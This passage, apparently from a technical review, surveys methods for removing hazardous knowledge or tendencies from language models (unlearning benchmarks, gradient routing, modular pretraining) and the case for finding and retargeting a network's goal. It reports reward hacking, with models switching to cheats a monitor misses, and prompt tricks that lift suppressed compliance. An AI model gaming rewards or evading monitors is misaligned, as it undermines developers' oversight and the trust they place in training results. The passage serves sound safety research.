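They also built a method called OracleGrad, to which they gave the true location and which could change no other weights. Its objective is simpler than SimNPO's. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. These are the results for e-mail addresses in the smaller model:

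| Method | Localization score | Correct on forget set | Correct on retain set | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |

The middle columns show the share of word pieces the model got right, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam scored out of 100. SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses, though it barely favoured the correct weights over others. OracleGrad's 0.915 was almost guaranteed, because it could change only weights in the right place. OracleGrad also made the model forget more than SimNPO did, with no loss on the retain set, and this result is more informative.

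The difference in side effects was much larger in the 7-billion-parameter model. SimNPO lowered that model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of personal detail, whereas OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the forgotten details would return when they trained the altered models a little further on other personal data. For e-mail addresses, large parts of the forget set came back in the AlphaEdit and MemFlex models. Less came back after SimNPO, and least after OracleGrad. We would expect this if the existing methods mostly suppress knowledge and targeting the right weights comes closer to erasing it.

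However, phone and licence numbers removed with SimNPO were as hard to relearn as those removed with OracleGrad, even though SimNPO's localization score was near chance. Accurate targeting is therefore not always necessary for durable removal, at least against the researchers' fairly simple test.

OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective and in how many weights it can change, as well as in whether those weights are the right ones. Some of its advantage might therefore come from changing only 15% of the weights, whichever they are. Lee and colleagues separated these factors by running the same objective on an equally large set of wrong weights, but the LACUNA experiments have no such control.

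The more serious limit is that the researchers chose where the knowledge was stored. LACUNA shows what engineers could do if knowledge were localized and they knew where, so it assumes premises 1 and 2. It doesn't show that knowledge learned in ordinary training is localized, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that it may not be. They cite earlier work in which attribution methods identified largely the same neurons for different memorized passages, much as Li and Subramani found largely the same MLP blocks behind different tasks. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, which is the idea behind gradient routing.

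### Knowledge with harmful and harmless uses

LACUNA was also easier than a real removal task because its forget and retain sets always contained different kinds of personal detail. Boglioni and colleagues chose this design after some methods did badly in early trials where both sets contained the same kind. A model might have to forget some people's e-mail addresses while retaining other people's phone numbers. Even so, AlphaEdit had trouble, and stronger settings lowered its scores on both sets almost equally.

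Hazardous knowledge is usually much more closely tied to what developers want to keep. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of high-school chemistry. Deleting everything a model knows about it might stop the model from producing dangerous information, but would also remove much that is harmless and useful.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, a preprint from October 2026, proposes a way to separate the two. Like ROME's choice of u, the method changes weights only in directions that other knowledge doesn't use. It has four steps:

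1. Collect harmless questions from the same field as the hazardous ones, run them through the model, and record the activations h that enter a chosen weight matrix.
2. Find the smallest set of directions, V, that accounts for 95% of this activity.
3. Construct a projection P = I − VVᵀ, which removes the part of any activation that lies along those directions.
4. Train a change to the weights, ΔW, that makes hazardous text less probable, but always apply it as ΔW·P.

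If a harmless activation lies entirely within V, then Ph = 0, and therefore

$$(\Delta W\, P)\,h = 0$$

The change has no effect on 95% of the harmless activity, but it can affect the remaining 5%. For the training in step 4, Ronchetti minimizes −c·tanh(L/c), where L is the model's loss on hazardous text and c is a constant. This levels off as L grows, so training doesn't keep making the text less probable without limit. Another version skips the training and uses the same projection to subtract the main hazardous directions from the weights in a single calculation.

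In the layers that Ronchetti altered, the harmless directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which seemed to leave plenty of room for such changes. But the share depends on how many harmless questions are used to calculate it. In the activations passing between layers, it grew from 4% with 10 questions to 16% with 100 and 27% with 500. A developer who wanted to protect all of a model's harmless uses would need many more questions, and nobody knows where the growth would stop.

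Ronchetti tested the trained version on four small open models, using cybersecurity as the hazardous field. The table shows three measures for each model before and after unlearning: how often it complied with hazardous requests, its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and its MMLU score.

| Model | Complied with hazardous requests | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU |
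|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen complied with far fewer hazardous requests but still answered the multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers a model toward refusing and doesn't erase the facts. Someone who had narrowed a problem to a few possibilities could still use the model to pick the right one.

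The effect on Gemma was much weaker. Ronchetti suggests that the method strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse, which would explain why it did nothing for SmolLM3, which almost never refused to begin with. This explanation doesn't account for Gemma, which refused 69% of hazardous requests before unlearning, not far below Qwen's 77%. A developer would have to test the method on each model.

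Granite is the only one of the four that lost much hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on either exam. Granite lost 77% of its score above that level on the hazardous-knowledge exam and 73% on the general-knowledge exam. It behaved like an integrated network, at least under this method.

Almost every model still complied with nearly all harmless requests after unlearning, but this result is weaker than it looks because Ronchetti counted only whether the model answered, not whether the answer was right. The evidence on durability is also thin. Qwen regained none of its lost hazardous knowledge after further training, whereas a version without the projection regained all of it, but Qwen had lost the answers to only about 23 of 1,987 questions. The preprint also does not compare its method with other published unlearning methods.

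### Rebuilding knowledge from harmless pieces

Even a perfect deletion could fail, wherever the knowledge was stored, because the model may be able to infer the deleted fact from others that remain. Suppose engineers erase every trace of the fact that Anna was born in Lyon. If the model still has the facts that Anna and her brother were born in the same city and that her brother was born in Lyon, it can infer where she was born.

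Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, raise a general objection to controlling capabilities by unlearning. A model that has lost a dangerous procedure may be able to reconstruct it from harmless knowledge that it kept. Deleting one route to a dangerous result could even lead the model to another that the developers hadn't considered. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that users can also put the missing information into the prompt.

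Near-decomposability would not solve this problem. In a perfectly decomposable network, engineers could delete the component for Anna's birthplace and leave the other two facts untouched, but the model could then rebuild the birthplace from those two facts. To prevent this, engineers would have to delete some of the supporting facts too. In *FaithUn*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the term "superficial unlearning" both for failing to erase connected knowledge that should go and for erasing unrelated knowledge that should stay. Avoiding both failures may be impossible for hazardous knowledge, because many of the connected facts are ordinary science.

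The objection is weaker when the deleted knowledge is hard to rebuild. A model that needs a long and error-prone chain of reasoning to recover a procedure is less dangerous than one that can recite it, so deletion could still help. But it helps less as models get better at reasoning, and a model with search tools might not need to rebuild the knowledge at all.

The objection hardly applies to arbitrary personal data. Nobody can deduce a driver's licence number from general knowledge, so it should not come back once deleted. This is one reason to expect more from unlearning in privacy cases, which Barez and colleagues consider its most viable use. It is also a reason not to rely too much on LACUNA when thinking about weapons, because the ability to design a pathogen is not a list of isolated facts. Even if engineers matched OracleGrad's results on naturally learned data, they would have shown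 only that they can delete such a list.

### What removal achieves in an integrated network

Now suppose that any set of components that stores a network's hazardous knowledge also stores much else. Engineers can still suppress the knowledge, and whether that is worth doing depends mostly on who has access to the weights.

If a company runs the model on its own servers, users can send prompts but can't freely retrain the model. If compliance fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, as it did in Qwen, a malicious user would need more attempts, and each one would give the company another chance to notice. But a determined user can partly reverse that fall by changing the prompt. When Ronchetti put one harmless example before each hazardous request, the suppressed Qwen model complied with 15.8% of the requests, compared with 1.5% without the example. The original model complied with 37.4% with the example and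 17.9% without it, so suppression still made misuse harder in both cases.

If the company publishes the weights, anyone with modest skill and equipment can train the model further. Barez and colleagues' paper on unlearning cites several studies in which a small amount of training brought supposedly unlearned knowledge back. One attacker with some time and expertise can therefore undo the suppression and share the restored model with everyone else.

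Stronger suppression also reduces general ability, as results from the one-step version of Ronchetti's method on Gemma show. When the projection protected directions covering 99% of harmless activity, the hazardous score fell by 1.0 point and the MMLU score by 0.6. When it protected only 90%, the hazardous score fell by 6.1 points and the MMLU score by 7.5. At the 90% setting, Gemma still scored 35% on the hazardous questions, 10 points better than guessing.

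## Training a network so that dangerous knowledge can be removed

Ordinary training does nothing to keep hazardous knowledge in one place, which is part of the reason why engineers have trouble finding it afterwards. Developers who haven't trained the model yet can choose the place in advance. They reserve some weights for the hazardous material, stop the other weights from learning it, and delete the reserved weights at the end. (Boglioni and colleagues restricted training in a similar way to build LACUNA, but their aim was to test unlearning methods.)

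An alternative to this approach is to filter the training data. Filtering holds up better than unlearning against further training, because the model has no hidden knowledge for that training to restore. But it is hard to decide what to leave out. Nobody can read a whole training set, so developers rely on classifiers that need little compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant text, but only 44% of what it flags is relevant. Filtering with it would discard more than 8% of the training data, over half of it needlessly. A classifier that flagged less text would discard less data but miss more of the hazardous text.

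### Gradient routing

Neural networks learn in small steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. In the forward pass, a language model reads some text and predicts each word piece from the ones before it. The loss measures how improbable the model made the actual text. In the backward pass, the computer calculates the gradient, which gives how the loss would change if any one weight increased slightly. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

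Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradient by a mask that depends on the data. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(z) \odot \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and L(z) for the loss on a piece of training data z. The mask m(z) holds one number for each weight. Training on z updates a weight as usual if its number is 1 and leaves it unchanged if its number is 0. The mask doesn't affect the forward pass, so weights that aren't being updated can still contribute to the prediction.

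Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct images from the half meant for 5 to 9. It did well on those digits but produced almost the same image for everything from 0 to 4. Digits don't separate like this by default. A network trained on only one group could reconstruct the other with little error, so much of what it had learned was useful for both.

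Another experiment suggested that the labels don't have to be complete. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and, in 13 of its 20 layers, let it learn to predict the word "California" only through a single dimension of its activations. Afterwards, that dimension was also linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although nobody had routed those words. They call it absorption when routing a narrow set of examples also captures related, unlabelled material. If absorption is reliable, gradient routing has an advantage over filtering, which can only remove what a classifier has found.

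### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version for removing a whole subject, which they call Selective Gradient Masking. In every block of the network, they reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons for the subject. They then divide the training text into three groups and treat each differently. If the subject is biology, the rules are:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
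|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network runs | Gradients of ordinary weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network runs | Normal | Both |

Biology text runs through the whole network so that the reserved weights can build on what the ordinary weights already do, such as handling grammar. Text labeled as non-biology runs without the reserved weights, which trains the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the engineers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

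Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations instead of weights. This interrupts the signal that earlier layers need for learning, and it lets some of the data meant to be forgotten change weights that stay in the model. In the biology test, their version ended training with about the same losses as a filtered model had reached after 20% of its training.

For that test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens (word pieces) of English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block. Wikipedia's own classifier had labelled 3.7% of the text as biology. They labelled a random 10% of the remaining text as non-biology and treated the other 90% as unlabelled. The unlabelled text contained some biology, because articles on other subjects also mention it.

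They compared the result with two filters, a weak one that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is the share of the training compute an ordinary model could do without and still reach the same loss. The last column shows how much biology text it took to bring each model back to an ordinary model's level.

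| Method | Penalty, general topics | Penalty, related sciences | Penalty, biology | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 5% | 38% | 99% | 92 million tokens |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95–96% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 95–96% | 92 million tokens |

Shilov and colleagues report a penalty on general topics of 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on these topics because they were trained on more general text with the compute that filtering freed up.

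The relearning results are the best evidence that the method erases knowledge and doesn't just suppress it. Relearning the removed biology took 92 million tokens, two-thirds of the about 137 million tokens of biology in the full training set, so an attacker would have to teach the model most of the subject again. Undoing RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, took only 13 million tokens.

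A model that was worse at everything might also relearn slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models from earlier in training, when their loss on general topics matched that of the masked model. The masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, but it recovered faster at the start, which suggests that training had removed some of the biology only superficially.

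### One module for each subject

Some users have good reasons to need hazardous knowledge, such as researchers who develop vaccines. A developer could give them the model from before the deletion, but the strict masking in the Wikipedia test also made that version bad at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced the penalty to 30% but made the deletion somewhat weaker (88%).

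Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for this purpose called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Next to the main MLP in each block, which they call the core, they add a small module for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

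where E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each switch mᵢ is 1 or 0. Text on virology runs through the core and the virology module. It always trains the module, but trains the core and other shared weights only some of the time (with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiment). General text trains the shared weights. Occasionally it runs with a random module switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules. With four modules, a single training run yields 16 possible combinations.

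Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio, which is essentially one minus a compute penalty. They record how an ordinary model's loss on a subject falls during training, and find the step at which it reached the same loss as the model they are testing. Dividing this by the equivalent step for the fully trained ordinary model gives

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the tested model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}$$

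where L⁻¹ converts a loss into a training step. Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology after s steps is 10·s⁻⁰·¹. After its full 10,000 steps, the loss is 3.98. If another model has a loss of 4.19 with the virology module off, its ratio is 0.60, because the ordinary model passed 4.19 at step 6,000. A loss of 4.05 would give 0.85. In this invented case, ratios of 0.60 and 0.85 come from losses only 3.5% apart, because a model needs a lot of training for small improvements near the end. A ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its knowledge or would get 60% of exam questions right.

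The researchers compared several methods on children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had to be removable from the model. MaxEnt is an unlearning method applied after training. DEMix gives each topic its own module, with no larger shared core. The table shows compute ratios, and the last column gives the ratio on the removed topics after brief retraining on them.

| Method | General topics | Sensitive topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
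|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM closely matched filtering, which needed a separate training run for each of five combinations of topics. MaxEnt removed less, and retraining almost completely reversed the removal. DEMix, which has the most separate modules of the four, performed worst on the removed topics, but only because it hardly learned anything, as each module had to learn basic language skills from its own small supply of stories. Some sharing between parts seems necessary for good performance, so a developer can't simply maximize separability.

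On more realistic data, Roland and colleagues used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As filtered models got larger, they fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects but not on the others, and GRAM showed the same pattern. This is encouraging, although they did only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

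A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when every document had a label. It trains the core on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each sensitive subject. It did worse than GRAM when several add-ons were on at once, and the two methods differed more when labels were missing.

### Absorption when labels are missing

Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and the add-on method had to treat the unlabelled half as ordinary text, including any virology in it. GRAM used that half to train the core and all the modules together. With every module off, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the other methods. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. The researchers had to shrink each module from about 10% of the width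 of an ordinary model's MLP to 1.25% to get this result, so it may depend on such settings.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled material gets into the wrong weights. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After the deletion, the model handled Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The masked model had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

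$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses. For models trained so that the knowledge could be removed, leakage fell as they grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

An invented example with two neurons shows how absorption might work. Labelled documents have trained a reserved neuron to respond to virology text with an activation of 4, while an ordinary neuron responds with 1. The correct prediction requires a total output of 10, and the reserved neuron already supplies 8. The network then trains on an unlabelled virology document, which leaves 2 to be learned. Training changes each neuron's outgoing weight in proportion to its activation, and the neuron's contribution to the output is that weight multiplied by the activation. If the activations stay fixed, the neurons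 therefore share the remaining 2 in the ratio 4² to 1². The ordinary neuron learns to supply 2/17, or about 0.12, instead of the full 10 it would have learned to supply without the reserved neuron.

In this example, the reserved neuron both leaves less to learn and takes most of what is left. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first effect "inoculation" and only the second "absorption". Nobody has confirmed that real networks work like this. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text did, which fits the explanation. But the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the ordinary weights, even though those weights learned very little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a gradient's direction may matter as well as its size. Ward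 and colleagues did not find a strong separation in their exploratory experiments, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

The mechanism matters because the researchers chose which labels to remove without regard to what the documents said. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of document. If a module learned virology from journal articles, it might respond only weakly to informal laboratory notes, and the ordinary weights would then learn more from them. It would also be good to see more independent replications, since Alex Cloud is a co-author of all four papers on gradient routing discussed here. (Shilov and colleagues do cite a related method from another group that also coped with half the labels missing.)

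### What a perfect deletion leaves behind

Even filtering, which these methods try to match, leaves a model with some ability in the removed subject. In the story experiment, a filtered model trained on no stories from the topic "A Deadline or Time Limit" still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on that topic, meaning it predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. GRAM's ratio was 0.61. Stories about deadlines use the same grammar, characters and plots as other stories, so a model trained on the others learns most of what it needs to predict them.

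When researchers gave the models the beginning of a story about a boy with ten minutes left before a fireworks display, the versions with the topic removed wrote fluently but dropped the time pressure. This is a fairly clean removal for a story, but a similar result would be less reassuring for knowledge about weapons, because the model might still rebuild a dangerous procedure from the science it kept, as it might after unlearning.

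The 0.65 comes from a tiny model, and in the larger experiments the ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over to any subject, while larger ones learn more that is specific to the subject. That would make deletion more effective in frontier models. But larger models are also better at rebuilding missing knowledge, and a test of how well a model predicts virology papers may not detect this.

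Subjects that overlap are harder to separate. In the Wikipedia test, the masked model's 38% penalty on related sciences was less than the strict filter's 67% but much more than the weak filter's 7%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model that knows no biology will have trouble with medicine. GRAM's settings make the trade-off explicit. On the stories, Roland and colleagues varied the probability that text on a sensitive topic also trains the shared weights:

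| Probability | General topics | Sensitive topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When data on the topics to be removed could update the shared weights, the model became better at everything, including those topics. Blocking these updates improved removal but made the rest of the model worse. Training can make a network more nearly decomposable, but some of the benefit of learning related things together is lost. This loss should be greatest for knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses, which is where developers most need removal to work.

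All of these results also rely on loss. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities. They did check that the higher loss was spread across many words and didn't come from a few extreme failures. Still, a model whose loss rises modestly could have lost a crucial step in a procedure or kept it.

No one has tested whether the separation survives the later stages of training that turn a language model into an assistant. Those stages update the weights again, which Roland and colleagues say could strengthen or erode the separation. Their largest model has 5 billion parameters, and they haven't tried the method in a production system. A user could also supply the missing information in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect this to get around their method, as it gets around filtering.

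### From knowledge to behaviour

The goal-replacement plan would benefit even more from a known location, since a goal is harder to find than a fact. Cloud and colleagues named the capacity for deception as a possible target and tested the idea on a toy problem. They trained an agent to reach two kinds of square on a grid, Diamond and Ghost, and routed what it learned about each to its own module. Deleting the Ghost module steered the agent toward Diamond, even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

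In a preprint from October 2026, Ward and colleagues extended this to reward hacking in language models, where a model earns a high score in training in a way its developers didn't intend. They added two sets of neurons to a trained model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor checked each attempt at a task for cheating. If it flagged an attempt, training on it updated only the neurons to be deleted. Otherwise, both sets were updated. The monitor didn't affect the reward, so hiding its cheating didn't earn the model a higher reward.

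In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor recognized. When the researchers penalized the cheating they detected, the model switched to a different kind on about 26% of attempts. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts during training, but on almost none after the researchers deleted the removable neurons. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both sets of neurons learned from everything, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the researchers deleted one set.

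This experiment provides little evidence about absorption, because the model was already earning full reward through the kind of cheating the monitor could recognize, and the other kinds never became common during training. Some of the experiments on toy tasks are more informative, since undetected cheating continued throughout training and the deletion still removed much of it. Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of other models' coding work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of that cheating was labeled. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. However, each method had only one training run, and the differences were much smaller without the prompt.

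So the approach can work for tendencies as well as knowledge, even when the labels are incomplete. But it does need some labels. People can provide them for reward hacking because they can often recognize a cheat, but deception is harder to label. Suppose one model gives honest answers because honesty is its goal, and another gives the same answers because it expects somebody to check them. Their training records would be identical, so no monitor based on those records could route the two motives to different weights.

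Developers could label crude lies and hope that more subtle deception uses the same internal features. This would depend on absorption, and Ward and colleagues say their method can fail if absorption does, since what the removable neurons learn from detected cheating may not carry over to undetected cheating. They also note that useful skills can end up in the removable neurons and be lost when those neurons are deleted. A goal would probably be especially hard to isolate, because the same training examples that teach a system what to pursue also teach it how to plan and act. Since Ward and colleagues froze the original model and trained only the added neurons, deleting some of those neurons can't remove a tendency that the original model already had.

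### Architectures built for locality or sparsity

Designers could also build networks whose parts interact less, whatever they learn. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) propose doing this through hardware. Modern AI chips exchange huge amounts of information easily, which favours densely connected networks. If communication between units were slow and limited, designers would have to give each unit more to do on its own, and each unit's function might be easier to identify.

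They argue by analogy with simpler statistical models. A generalized additive model makes a prediction by adding up separate functions of each input:

$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Changing f₁ leaves the contributions of the other inputs the same. However, the model can represent the combined effects of inputs only if it includes terms such as g(x₁, x₂), which make it less separable. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. Such terms are hard to avoid in language, because the effect of a word depends heavily on the words around it.

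Seet and colleagues expect local architectures to compete mainly on smaller datasets, and doubt that companies would accept worse performance for interpretability alone. Their paper is a proposal and has no experiments on language models. They cite one method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which penalizes connections between distant neurons. It made networks more modular with a slight loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

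Sparsity has more experimental evidence. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Ablating a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that researchers could individually explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models.

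Comparing models with a similar loss ignores the extra resources needed to bring a sparse model to that loss. The 2026 paper says only that sparse models retain "some language modeling capability", which is far less than frontier systems have. The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the sparse models' activations and those of an existing ordinary model. These might let engineers study a capable model through a sparse one instead of replacing it.

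Small circuits help with removal but are not sufficient. Sparsity doesn't determine where hazardous knowledge goes, so engineers would still have to find it, and they can learn little from a simple task's circuit about knowledge that the model uses in thousands of ways. Smaller circuits also aren't necessarily specialized by subject. Roland and colleagues cite a 2025 study that trained networks to form clusters with little interaction between them. The circuits shrank, but the clusters did not become more specialized in particular tasks.

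## The argument for finding and replacing a network's goal

Developers choose how to score a network during training, but they don't directly choose its goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. The agent could learn the goal of reaching doors or the goal of reaching red things, since both earn the same reward in those mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent with the second goal would competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

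Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for this kind of mismatch between the training objective and the goal the system actually pursues. The outer alignment problem is choosing a training objective that matches what the designers want.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a direct solution to inner alignment in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). His strategy, "Just Retarget the Search", is a version of the goal-replacement plan, and it rests on two assumptions:

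1. The network has an internal concept of the intended target, such as human values or what the user wants.
2. The network runs a general-purpose internal search, which is a process that takes in a goal and returns a plan for achieving it, and which accepts many different goals.

With good enough interpretability tools, engineers would identify the concept and the search, then rewire the search (or set its input) to aim it at the concept.

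Wentworth thinks engineers may have to build the target from several of the network's concepts because no single one matches it. They may also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while the search is still forming, so that a capable system with the wrong goal never exists. He doesn't consider the strategy robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. His main claim is that the strategy would eliminate the inner alignment problem and leave only the outer one.

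### A planner and a lookup table

An invented example shows why the second assumption matters. A robot moves one cell at a time on an empty 5 by 5 grid, and its goal is the top right corner, (5, 5). We could build it as a planner that stores the goal as one pair of coordinates, (gₓ, g_y). Before each step, it calculates the distance to the goal from each neighbouring cell,

$$|x - g_x| + |y - g_y|$$

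and moves to a cell where the distance is smaller. To send the robot to the opposite corner, we change the pair to (1, 1).

We could also build the robot as a lookup table, with an arrow for each cell and "stay" for the goal. The arrows point right until the last column and then up. For the new goal, every arrow has to point left or down, the entry at (5, 5) has to become an arrow, and the entry at (1, 1) has to become "stay". All 25 entries change. (Moving the goal by only one cell, to (4, 5), would take six changes.)

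We can find the goal by following the arrows in the table, but no single entry controls it. If we replace "stay" at (5, 5) with a left arrow, the robot steps to (4, 5), and the unchanged arrow there sends it back.

The two robots can take identical routes as long as the goal stays the same, so watching them wouldn't tell us which is which. Psychologists have a test for this, which Abel and Ho (2026) describe in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They move the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat stops going to the old place after very little training, they take this as evidence that it has a goal and not just a habit. Our planner would also change its route as soon as it received new coordinates, while the table would keep sending its robot to the old corner. (The rat still wants water, and only its information about where to find it has changed. In the grid, the coordinates do both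 jobs.)

### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

Their compression argument gives one reason to expect trained networks to become optimizers. Some tasks require very complex behaviour, and training tends to favour compact ways of producing it. Search is compact because the network stores only a method for finding good actions. In our example, the planner's formula is the same length for any grid, while the table grows from 25 entries on the small grid to 10,000 on a 100 by 100 grid. A table for every possible goal would need an arrow for each combination of cell and goal, which is 625 arrows on the small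 grid and 100 million on the large one.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search becomes more useful as situations become more varied. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each requiring different behaviour. Training can apply a total of P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the range of behaviours still under consideration. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up, and divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

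$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

This is largest when f′(x) = N, so strengthening the search helps until one more bit of search takes N bits of training. Suppose, for example, that P is 2,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 20 situations, the best x is 1, and search supplies 1 of the 100.5 bits that each situation gets. With 200 situations, the best x is 10, and search supplies 10 of the 15 bits. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model and say that many of its assumptions are questionable.

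These arguments support search in general. Wentworth's *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) gives a reason to expect a search that accepts different goals. Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle includes smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A search that accepts any destination can solve these by calling itself with a new goal, so one compact process does the work of several.

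One commenter on that post disputed the compression step, arguing that common training methods favour small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. The commenter added that if networks were so compressible, researchers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but that in practice performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Another replied that the two preferences may be nearly equivalent, and that a factor of two already leaves a lot of freedom in the weights. The first commenter also thought that the argument from recursion applied only to networks that run in loops, not to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Even so, the post made this commenter considerably more inclined to expect internal search.

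Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that pressure for speed works against search, because training can calculate useful rules in advance. Training also proceeds in small steps, so it may never reach a search that improves performance only once most of its parts are in place.

### Heuristics learned for the old goal

Many systems may lie somewhere between the planner and the table. Searching through every possible plan takes too long, so practical searches use heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first. Suppose a third robot stores its goal as coordinates but also stores, for each cell, an estimate of the distance to the goal that it learned when the goal was (5, 5). Before moving, it plans a whole route using A*, a standard route-finding method. It examines cells in order of their score,

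$$\text{score} = \text{steps from the start} + \text{stored estimate}$$

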